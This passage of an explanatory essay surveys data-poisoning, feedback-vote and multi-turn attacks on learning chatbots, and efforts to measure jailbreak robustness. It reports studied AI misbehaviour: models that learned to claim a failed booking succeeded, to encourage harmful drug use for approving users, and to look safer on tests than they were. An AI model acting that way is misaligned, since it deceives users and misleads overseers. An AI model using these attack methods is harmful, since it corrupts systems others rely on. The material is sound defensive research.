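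Suppose the bot starts with 1,000 ordinary messages and, for now, that all new messages are hostile. If the bot weighs every message equally, the first hostile message has a weight of 1/1,001 and moves the average by R/1,001. The second moves it by R/1,002. After i hostile messages, the average has moved by R × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/(1,000 + i)), which is very close to R × ln(1 + i/1,000). A shift of d times R therefore takes about 1,000 × (e^d − 1) hostile messages. Each new message moves the average less than the one before because the attackers' earlier messages count as past data.

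Now suppose the bot gradually forgets old messages by always giving the newest one a weight of 1/1,000. Each hostile message then moves the average by R/1,000, however many came before.

| Shift in the average | Hostile messages needed if all messages weigh the same | Hostile messages needed if the newest always weighs 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2R | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
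| 5R | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Both columns match Kloft and Laskov's theorems. Measured in units of R, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) in the first case, where n is the number of starting points, and exactly i/n in the second, where n is the size of the memory. Barreno and colleagues had published the exponential formula for the first case four years earlier. Weighing all history equally, as the learner does in the first case, limits the attacker, but it also makes the learner adapt more and more slowly, and adapting is usually the reason for learning online.

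Kloft and Laskov looked for a safer rule for discarding stored data points. Whether the learner discarded the oldest point or a random one, the attacker progressed at much the same steady rate. Discarding the point most similar to the new one seemed more promising because it keeps the collection varied, but in simulations the attacker still advanced steadily, and faster when the data had more dimensions. The attack also worked in an experiment with real web requests, at about half the speed the simple formula predicts.

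The amount of data an attacker needs also depends on how often the learner retrains. Barreno and colleagues analysed an attacker who supplies all the data to a learner that weighs every point equally and retrains T times. If d is between 1 and T, a shift of d times R takes at least ((T − 1)/(T − d))^(T − 1) points. A shift of 5R is impossible with five retrainings or fewer. It takes at least 3,125 points with six retrainings, 198 with ten, and about 55 if the learner can retrain as often as the attacker likes. These numbers are small because this version of the model starts with no honest data. Each retraining lets the attacker start again from a boundary that has already moved, so even before anyone filters the data, a developer who retrains every few months gives attackers far fewer chances than one who updates after every message.

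### What honest users do to the result

So far we have assumed that every new message is hostile, which is unrealistic for a popular chatbot. Suppose instead that a share v of the messages are hostile and the honest ones all sit at the original average. In the forgetful bot, each hostile message pushes the average away by R/1,000, while each honest message pulls it back by 1/1,000 of the current shift. The two effects balance when v × R = (1 − v) × shift, so the shift settles at vR/(1 − v).

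If a fifth of the messages are hostile, the average settles R/4 away from where it started, and the trolls can't push it further by continuing at that rate. It gets halfway there after about 870 messages, counting both hostile and ordinary ones. The trolls would need to send half of all messages to hold the average a full R away. Kloft and Laskov derive the same ceiling and consider it a much stronger guarantee than the exponential formula, because an attacker with a small share of the data fails even with unlimited time. They also simulated an attacker with 5% of the data against a learner with a memory of 100,000 points, and the average followed the predicted curve over half a million steps.

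The ceiling holds only if the learner keeps accepting honest points. Kloft and Laskov first assume that it always does, which they call rather artificial, and then drop the assumption. Real users differ, so as the average moves, the politest of them fall outside R and the bot stops learning from them. The trolls then make up a larger share of the accepted points, and the average can move faster. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the share of honest points the learner rejects. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning. The ceiling becomes R × (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)). With a fifth of the traffic hostile, a limit of 1% raises the ceiling only from 0.25R to 0.26R, while a limit of 10% raises it to 0.39R. Without such a limit, attackers who send more than half the traffic can eventually move the average so far that all the honest users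 fall outside R and can no longer pull it back.

Forgetting also helps a bot recover. If the trolls leave once they have moved the average by R/2, halving the shift takes about 690 honest messages in the forgetful bot, compared with about 1,650 in the bot that weighs everything equally. The hobbyist's bot, which became much less racist over some months of ordinary use, may have recovered in this way, but nobody has published enough about it to check.

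Tay held up during 4chan's first six hours, but these results make that evidence against a fast learner only if trolls made up a large share of its traffic. At Tay's average of about 100 posts a minute, the forgetful bot would have got most of the way to its ceiling in well under an hour. But if only one message in 20 was hostile, that ceiling was R/19, too low for anyone to notice. There is no public figure for the trolls' actual share.

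An average is also a poor model of a bot that retrieves stored lines, as Cleverbot does. For such a bot, v should be the hostile share of conversations similar to the current one. If 20 people mention an obscure subject in a day and 18 of them are trolls, v is 90% for that subject, even if trolls are a tiny minority overall.

Even a small share of hostile examples can still defeat some kinds of learner. Barreno and colleagues report a 1993 result by Kearns and Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction of the training examples. Such an attacker can generally stop a learner from reliably getting its error rate down to ε if the fraction is at least ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the examples. The averaging bot does better because it rejects extreme points and each point can move it only a little. A neural network does not automatically have either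 protection.

### A fixed model that rarely fails

Users can't change a model with frozen weights and no stored state, but they can still search for inputs that make it fail. Suppose each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure in m tries is then 1 − 0.9999^m, which is 9.5% for 1,000 tries and 63% for 10,000. A developer who tests the model 1,000 times before release will therefore probably see no failures.

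A few scattered failures might attract little notice if nobody could repeat them. They become a bigger problem when somebody finds an input that reliably causes them and tells other people. If an input that causes a failure half the time grows to 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.51%. Even if only one message in 5,000 used this input, the failure rate would double. No weight has changed, so the first sum in the formula for the change in F is zero and the second accounts for all of the rise.

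Unlike the averaging bot, the fixed model returns to its 0.01% failure rate as soon as people stop using the trick, because it has nothing to unlearn. But the trick will still work for anyone who remembers it until the developer blocks it or replaces the model.

Real users violate the independence assumption. People trying to make a model fail notice which attempts came close and vary those, so they may need far fewer than 10,000 messages. Barreno and colleagues give the two extremes for a system that tells the attacker whether it accepted an input. An attacker who knows nothing about the kind of boundary the system draws may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only "a few well-chosen probes". A chatbot gives more feedback than an accept-or-reject filter, since the wording of a refusal can hint at what to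 try next, but experiments are needed to show how much this helps in practice.

Ordinary users' messages depart from independence in the opposite direction, because many of them are nearly the same. Suppose 10,000 messages consist of 100 different questions, each asked by 100 people, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. That amounts to only 100 independent tries, so the chance of at least one failure is about 1%, rather than the 63% for 10,000 independent tries. A large number of users without incident is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks if most of them ask the same questions.

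A failure rate of one in 10,000 can also describe two different models. One fails on every input with a probability of 1/10,000. The other always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both would do equally well, on average, in a test that tried 1,000 different inputs once each. But if someone finds an input that makes the second model fail, they can share it and anyone can use it to cause the same failure, as with Tay's echo command. Sending an input to the first model again will almost never reproduce a failure. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to resend each failing input many times.

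Developers can make the search harder. Barreno and colleagues suggest limiting what attackers can find out about the training data and procedure, though they concede that attackers may get around this by combining prior knowledge with probing. The 2006 paper proposes watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the boundary of what the system accepts, which could reveal systematic probing, but warns that this kind of detection can turn into an arms race. Changes that protect a system against its worst inputs also tend to make it somewhat less effective on average.

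### The objection that context changes the weights

The line between a learner and a fixed model is less clear for language models than for spam filters. A frozen language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, an ability called in-context learning. Some researchers argue that the context acts much like a temporary change to the weights. If they are right, a user who types a long hostile conversation is in a sense temporarily retraining the model, even though its weights stay frozen.

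von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made the comparison precise for a simple case. They studied self-attention, the part of a transformer (the design behind most current language models) that combines information from different places in the context. Their task was linear regression, in which the context contains pairs of inputs and answers, followed by a new input whose answer the model must predict.

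Suppose the context holds two input-answer pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. Ordinary training could start with a weight w = 0, predict w times the input, and take one step to reduce the average squared error. With a suitable step size (0.4, if the error is halved in the usual way), w moves from 0 to 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. Attention can make the same prediction without w. It compares the new input with each earlier input by multiplying them, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each result by the corresponding answer, adds the products to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scales the total by a constant, here 0.2, to get 6. The constant is part of the model's frozen weights, while the two pairs come only from the context.

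Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer can reproduce one training step in this way for any such regression problem. They then trained layers on many random regression problems and found that the layers performed as well as a training step, with weights that closely matched the hand-constructed ones. They expected this to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

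Others have doubted that in-context learning in real language models is equivalent to gradient descent. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that the mathematical match relies on leaving out softmax, the step in which practical transformers rescale attention scores so that they add up to one. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural text. They found that examples in the context changed its outputs differently from training steps on the same kind of data, and that the two methods differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

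Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, have a version of the objection that avoids the first of these problems. In a transformer, the output of attention passes to an ordinary network, whose first step multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Call the output of attention a when the context is absent and a_C when it is present. We can then look for a change ΔW that, without the context, would give the same result as the context does with the original weights:

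(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

The smallest such change is ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖², where aᵀ is the vector a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. This works for any kind of attention, provided a isn't zero. For an example with single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W is 2, a is 3 and a_C is 4.5. With the context, the result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 gives the same result without the context, since 3 × 3 = 9.

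Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to later layers of the model. They too tested it only on simple regression tasks.

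The equivalence is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because the formula holds for any context, including gibberish, and even for an untrained model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues point this out, and add that the resemblance to training follows partly from the algebra. On regression problems, they found that the implied weight changes reduced error in much the same way as real training on the same examples, which is some evidence that the changes are useful. Nobody has shown that this carries over to a chatbot in a long argument with a hostile user.

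More important for whether users alter a released system, no computer ever carries out the change, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. The change ends with the context, and the next user's conversation starts from the original weights. The implied change also varies within a conversation, because it depends on the word the model is processing. If another word gives a = 4 and a_C = 5, the equivalent weight is 2.5 instead of 3. A real training step instead produces one set of weights that applies to every later input from every user.

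So we can count context as part of the input x, as long as x means the whole conversation so far and not just the latest message. A troll who has spent an hour steering a frozen model is then sending an unusual x, while other users are not. That hour may still greatly affect the troll's own conversation. A developer who tested only short conversations has little evidence about r(x) for long ones, even though the weights are the same.

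The effect of a context can outlast the conversation if somebody saves it. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single fixed change to the weights, called a "thought patch", that would approximate the effect of one context on any query. They fitted it to as many as 100 sample queries and tested it on 100 others. With more samples, the patched model came closer to matching the model with the full context. The experiment used a one-layer transformer doing regression, but the principle is general. A developer who installed such a patch would turn one conversation into a lasting change for everyone. A chatbot's saved memory can bring back much of the same effect for one user without changing the weights.

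## Experiments on systems that learn from their users

In 2008, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried a causative attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads.

### A spam filter retrained on attackers' mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), assumed that an organisation trains one copy of the spam filter SpamBayes on all its employees' mail and retrains it every week or so. An attacker sends spam full of words that also occur in legitimate mail. SpamBayes correctly learns that these messages are spam, but it also learns to associate their words with spam, so it starts to block legitimate mail.

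The researchers simulated this with an archive of real email. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Everyone in such an organisation would lose mail, because they all share the filter.

The way SpamBayes scores words explains why so few messages were enough. Leaving out a smoothing step, a word's score is

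score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "invoice" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages containing "invoice", the score is 0.68. A word that appears in 90% of all mail would hardly move. The attacker has only 1% of the messages but supplies most of the spam that contains the rarer words.

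The attacker's share of the text was also much larger than 1%, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

An attacker may instead want to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in that message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

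*Rapid Poison* (2026) describes similar attacks on a newer kind of filter, a detector of harmful requests that the developer quickly retrains when new attacks appear. One version made the detector block harmless queries even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Another made it wrongly flag every request in a set of coding tasks but no ordinary chats, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary chats would have missed the problem.

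### Trolls who mislabel messages

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how a chatbot could learn from a crowd that includes trolls. They trained a small classifier, rather than the chatbot itself, to decide whether a message is safe or offensive. Each simulated user supplied and labelled about ten messages. Half the users were honest, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The classifier's error rate on a separate set of clean messages rose from 4% to 31%; guessing would give 50%. Those errors would affect anyone who used a chatbot that relied on the classifier.

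To find the bad labels, the researchers trained several classifiers, each on part of the data, and compared their predictions with users' labels on the rest. A disagreement suggests a wrong label. The developer can then discard that message, everything from users who disagree too often, or both.

| What the developer discards | Error if all users are honest | Error if half are ordinary trolls | Error if half are "gaslight trolls" |
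|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| All messages from suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the troll data (possible only in a simulation) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Discarding both worked best against ordinary trolls, because a troll's other messages help show that a doubtful label is wrong. But only 54% of what this method discarded was troll data, so the classifier lost nearly as many useful examples as harmful ones. With a crowd of honest users, the defence raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

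All three defences in the table did worse than no defence against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe. This was because the classifiers used to judge the trolls had learned from the trolls' own data, which contained no correctly labelled examples of this kind of message.

The researchers also tested their approach on messages the public sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, and again found that a user's other messages helped identify the bad ones. They trained each classifier only once, but note that over repeated rounds of learning, errors might compound or the system might correct itself.

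### One user's votes

Many people can give a chatbot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person's votes could change a model for everyone. The attacker can choose what to ask and how to vote, but the model writes the replies. The attacker therefore prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false claim and sometimes a true one, and upvotes the false claim.

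The researchers used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker's made up 10%, and the rest came from a standard collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, is designed for this kind of vote. For a reply y to a prompt x, it uses the quantity

r(x, y) = log [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

which is zero if training has not changed the probability of that reply. An upvote pushes r up and a downvote pushes it down. Since the weights are shared, a push on the attacker's prompt can also change the replies to other people's prompts.

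In the experiment, the researchers asked the trained model about an invented animal, without any of the attacker's setup, and let it choose between a true statement and a false one. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

Adding more honest feedback gave little protection. In a version with fake financial news, training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. The averaging bot would hardly have changed with 1% of its data hostile, but here most of the honest feedback was about other subjects, so it did little to cancel the attacker's votes.

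These figures come from questions with two options, but people usually ask chatbots open questions. When the researchers asked open questions, the attack on facts mostly failed. The model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news in every run with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack was much more effective at getting the model to write insecure code, which it did in 60% of open-ended tasks with only 10% of the data poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

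The training method matters too. The researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The effect was only about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, though they call the results comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result when 10% of the pairs were designed to teach two models to be negative about AI. The models learned to prefer the poisoned replies, but this only partly affected what they wrote. This may be because DPO rewards a model for ranking one reply above another, which doesn't necessarily make the higher-ranked reply likely.

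Theory doesn't settle how many votes an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them. It also cites work on efficient attacks that flip a small, well-chosen subset of existing comparisons, but someone with an ordinary account can't flip other people's votes.

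### Manipulation without a hostile user

Ordinary users can also make a model worse by rewarding the wrong replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 over several rounds to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. None of the simulated users was trying to corrupt the model.

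In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and gives a low rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users talk to a chatbot therapist about something harmful they want to do, such as taking drugs, and give high ratings for encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.

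Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers made only some of the users "gameable". Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from what they had said about themselves and to encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm falls mainly on people like those whose ratings taught the model to behave that way, unlike in the vote attack, where one person's behaviour changes the replies that others get.

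In the notation of the previous section, r(x) rose for a small group of inputs and stayed about the same for the rest. When 2% of users were gameable, standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. A test would need to include conversations with gameable users to find the problem.

The experiment's weak point is that Williams and colleagues simulated the ratings instead of collecting them from real users. They also concede that one of their scenarios is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of people rate harmful replies highly, which is plausible, but the experiment can't show how common such people are or how consistently they would do so. The researchers did find similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

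Stored state can also go wrong without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gave AI agents routine conversations and examined the files where they keep notes about the user. The agents made risky changes to these files, mostly to their memories. A smaller test based on real conversations gave similar results. With some models, routine chats did nearly as much damage as a deliberate attempt to plant something. A bad note affects only that user's agent.

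### Updating the model during a conversation

The language models in these experiments learned in batches, as they would under periodic retraining. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a service that updates after each message. The service keeps the main weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on what the user types. The adapter lasts until the conversation ends.

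The researchers wrote 100 conversations that each began harmlessly and built up over 12 messages to a harmful request. They tested four small open models, sending the same messages to an updating version of each model and to a frozen copy. Nobody is known to have made this comparison with Tay.

The frozen copies complied with the final request 34% of the time on average, and the updating models 47% of the time. Learning therefore added 13 percentage points, but the frozen copies' rate was already more than two thirds of the updating models' rate. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each final request and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied, the average gap grew to 22 points.

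The gap came mostly from what the models learned, not from updating itself. When the researchers let a model answer the hostile messages but trained its adapter on unrelated or harmless text, most of the gap disappeared. Updating also did not consistently help two other kinds of attack, whose earlier messages contained no openly harmful requests.

No other user was affected, because the service discards the adapter when the conversation ends. Even within the conversation, the change was narrow. On one model, the researchers removed the earlier messages from the context and kept only the adapter. The model then complied with 8% of the requests targeted in the adapters' training, but with only about 2% of other harmful requests, compared with 1% without an adapter. A service that merged users' adapters into one shared model might behave differently, but the researchers didn't test that.

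### Defences and what they cost

The most obvious defence is to filter hostile messages before the system learns from them. In a test by Feng and colleagues, a screening model flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. The messages became openly harmful as each attack went on, which made them easy to recognise. The researchers tested only attacks, so the results don't show how many innocent messages the filter would have discarded.

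Filters do much worse when no single example looks wrong. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on crowdsourced training data, 2% of it poisoned. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. An upvote for a dull but false sentence about an animal would probably be just as hard to spot.

Filtering can also replace one harmful behaviour with another. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores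 on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

A developer can score how reliable each person is, as Ju and colleagues did, instead of judging each message. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a gentler version for paid annotators. It estimates each annotator's reliability from how they agree with others, then gives less reliable annotators less influence on training. This improved results on models with up to 8 billion weights. However, the method was built for inconsistent annotators, so it may not catch a group of trolls who all vote the same way.

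Removing unreliable people also changes whose views the model learns. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data about which replies are harmful, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). The new verdicts may be better, since the removed answers may have been close to random. But a developer who removes people this way to get rid of trolls will also change the model's standards on questions the trolls never answered.

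A third approach is to hold an update back until it passes a test. Nelson and colleagues tried this on the spam filter by training small copies with and without each new message and rejecting any message that made the copies noticeably worse. On a validation set of 50 messages, training on an ordinary spam message reduced the number of correct decisions on legitimate mail by at most 4.4 on average. Each of the messages stuffed with common words reduced it by at least 6.8, so a simple cut-off caught all of them and rejected no ordinary spam. The method failed against the attack on a single future message because nothing in the validation set resembled that message. It also requires extra training runs for every new message, which take little computation for a program that counts words but would take a great deal for a large language model.

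Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in and adjusting the score at which the filter classifies a message as spam. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but even when attack mail was only 1% of the total, the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

A language-model developer would more likely test a whole new version before release, and the result would depend heavily on which tests it chose. The model that treated the invented animal as real would have passed a general knowledge test, and the therapist model that encouraged 2% of its users would have passed the sycophancy and toxicity tests. To catch either problem, the developer would have to guess what users had taught the model and test for it.

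### How real updates differ from laboratory ones

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that Meta ran on real users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can give replies a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. The researchers first trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to write replies that scored well on this prediction, and on helpfulness and safety as judged by models that had learned from paid annotators.

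In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user did not want to leave. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. A version that gave hearts a third of the weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and its helpfulness score was only 4% lower.

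This supports the central claim of Williams and colleagues, that ordinary users' approval can teach a model behaviour nobody wanted. A premature goodbye is much less serious than encouraging drug use, though. It also shows that the laboratory experiments are simpler than a real product in several ways. LLM Hypnosis trained directly on the votes alone, whereas Meta put a prediction model between the votes and the chatbot and trained for other goals at the same time. Either difference could weaken an attack. Meta's prediction model also tended to penalise proper refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers kept the hostile examples and relied on the separate safety score to counteract them.

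Han and colleagues also recommend using the prediction model to decide whether to release a new version. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. This check would stop a version that users like less, but not one that had learned to please them in a harmful way, so the researchers say developers should combine it with checks on safety and accuracy.

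A real product also has far more feedback, but this protects it less than the number of users suggests. Only about one Meta AI reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers therefore overrepresented those replies until they made up 10% of a million training examples, which gave each one about 110 times the weight of a reply without a heart. Someone who gave 200 hearts would supply 0.2% of the 100,000 positive examples, which is less than the 1% in the fake news experiment but not negligible. If all 200 were about the same obscure subject, there might be hardly any other votes on it. Meta's experiment had no planted attacker, so it can't show whether the prediction model would have learned such a pattern or passed it on to the chatbot.

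## Experiments on models whose weights do not change

Feng and colleagues' frozen models learned nothing from the conversations, yet they complied with about a third of the harmful requests. Freezing the weights stops users from changing a model, but failures can still become more common after release. The model generates words partly at random, so a question that got a hundred good replies can still get a bad one. Users can also start sending different messages, and people can spend more time looking for failures and find some that were there from the start.

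### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the smaller set how bad the worst queries would be after release. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

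Their method needs more than one reply per query, because two queries may both get a refusal on the first try even if one would produce the unwanted behaviour once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows that behaviour. This is r(x) from the theory section, limited to one kind of failure.

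Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, the researchers assume that

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It applies only to the riskiest queries, so they fit c and k to the ten riskiest in the test.

As an invented example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability Q of at least 1 in 10,000, and that one in 1,000 has a Q of at least 1 in 100. Between those two points, −log₁₀ Q halves from 4 to 2. If it halves again each time the number of queries, n, grows tenfold, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce a failure one time in 10, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one time in 3. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but 100,000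 queries after release would probably produce several.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to simulate a test and up to 90,000 others to simulate deployment. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling whole replies.

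In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

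An estimate that is off by a factor of ten could put a query's failure rate at one in 1,000 tries when it is really one in 100. A developer could still use it to tell that a problem will probably appear after release, but not to determine the failure rate.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller but more realistic experiment, where they were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, although a keyword doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

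Randomness in sampling can be enough for an attack to succeed. Jones and colleagues found that someone who asks many different questions once each can become almost certain to get a harmful answer, even if no single question reliably produces one. Their result extends the earlier formula for repeated tries to questions with different chances of success.

The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might use for a sales or medical assistant. They gave the model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by an average of 5 percentage points. It was off by 14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, which are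 the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

In these experiments, both the model and the mix of queries stay the same, so both sums in our formula for the change in F are zero. The number of failures rises because people send more queries, not because the failure rate rises. Jones and colleagues say that historical queries may often represent future ones, but they didn't test what happens when the mix changes. They also didn't check forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test, and a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries.

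Their simulated attackers didn't learn from the model's replies either. Failure rates measured with fixed attacks understate those under attackers who adapt.

### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

Some testers measure how hard it is for an adaptive attacker to succeed. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first system and more than 7 hours to get them from the second.

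The second system was about 40 times harder to break by this measure, but the finished attacks worked about equally well on both. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A system that takes longer to break is stronger and will keep out people who give up after an hour, but it may still have failures.

The time needed to break a system also depends on what the attacker already knows. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known vulnerability, so somebody else had already done most of the search. The second system required a new attack.

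Protection also varies a lot within a single system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the Institute's red team (its simulated attackers), gave times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute attributes most of the differences between systems to how much work developers put into safeguards. More capable models were hardly any more robust. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

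In 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. The earlier test, in which it took seven hours, concerned biology, the area developers defend most heavily, so the shorter time here doesn't show that safeguards got weaker.

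OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure may therefore apply to a weaker system than the one released to the public. The security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* says that OpenAI's safety document for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the Institute's pre-launch testing, some developed within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated those particular attacks.

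*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

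This is consistent with what the Institute found on GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI had fixed some attacks by then, and the two teams may differ in skill, access and methods. Also, a $14,000 search that finds nothing sets only a lower limit on the cost of finding a working attack, which might be $15,000 or $1 million.

The hours experts need to jailbreak a model are also getting harder to interpret, because experts now automate much of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute using an algorithm to send a model thousands of questions and prompts. In February 2026 the Institute introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. If next year's search takes half as long, the model's defences may be weaker, or the team may have better tools.

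Both measures estimate the effort needed to find an attack for the first time. Copying the attack takes far less effort, as with Tay's echo command. An expert might spend a day finding a jailbreak that a stranger can then copy in a minute, until the developer blocks it.

### Attacks that change while the detector stays the same

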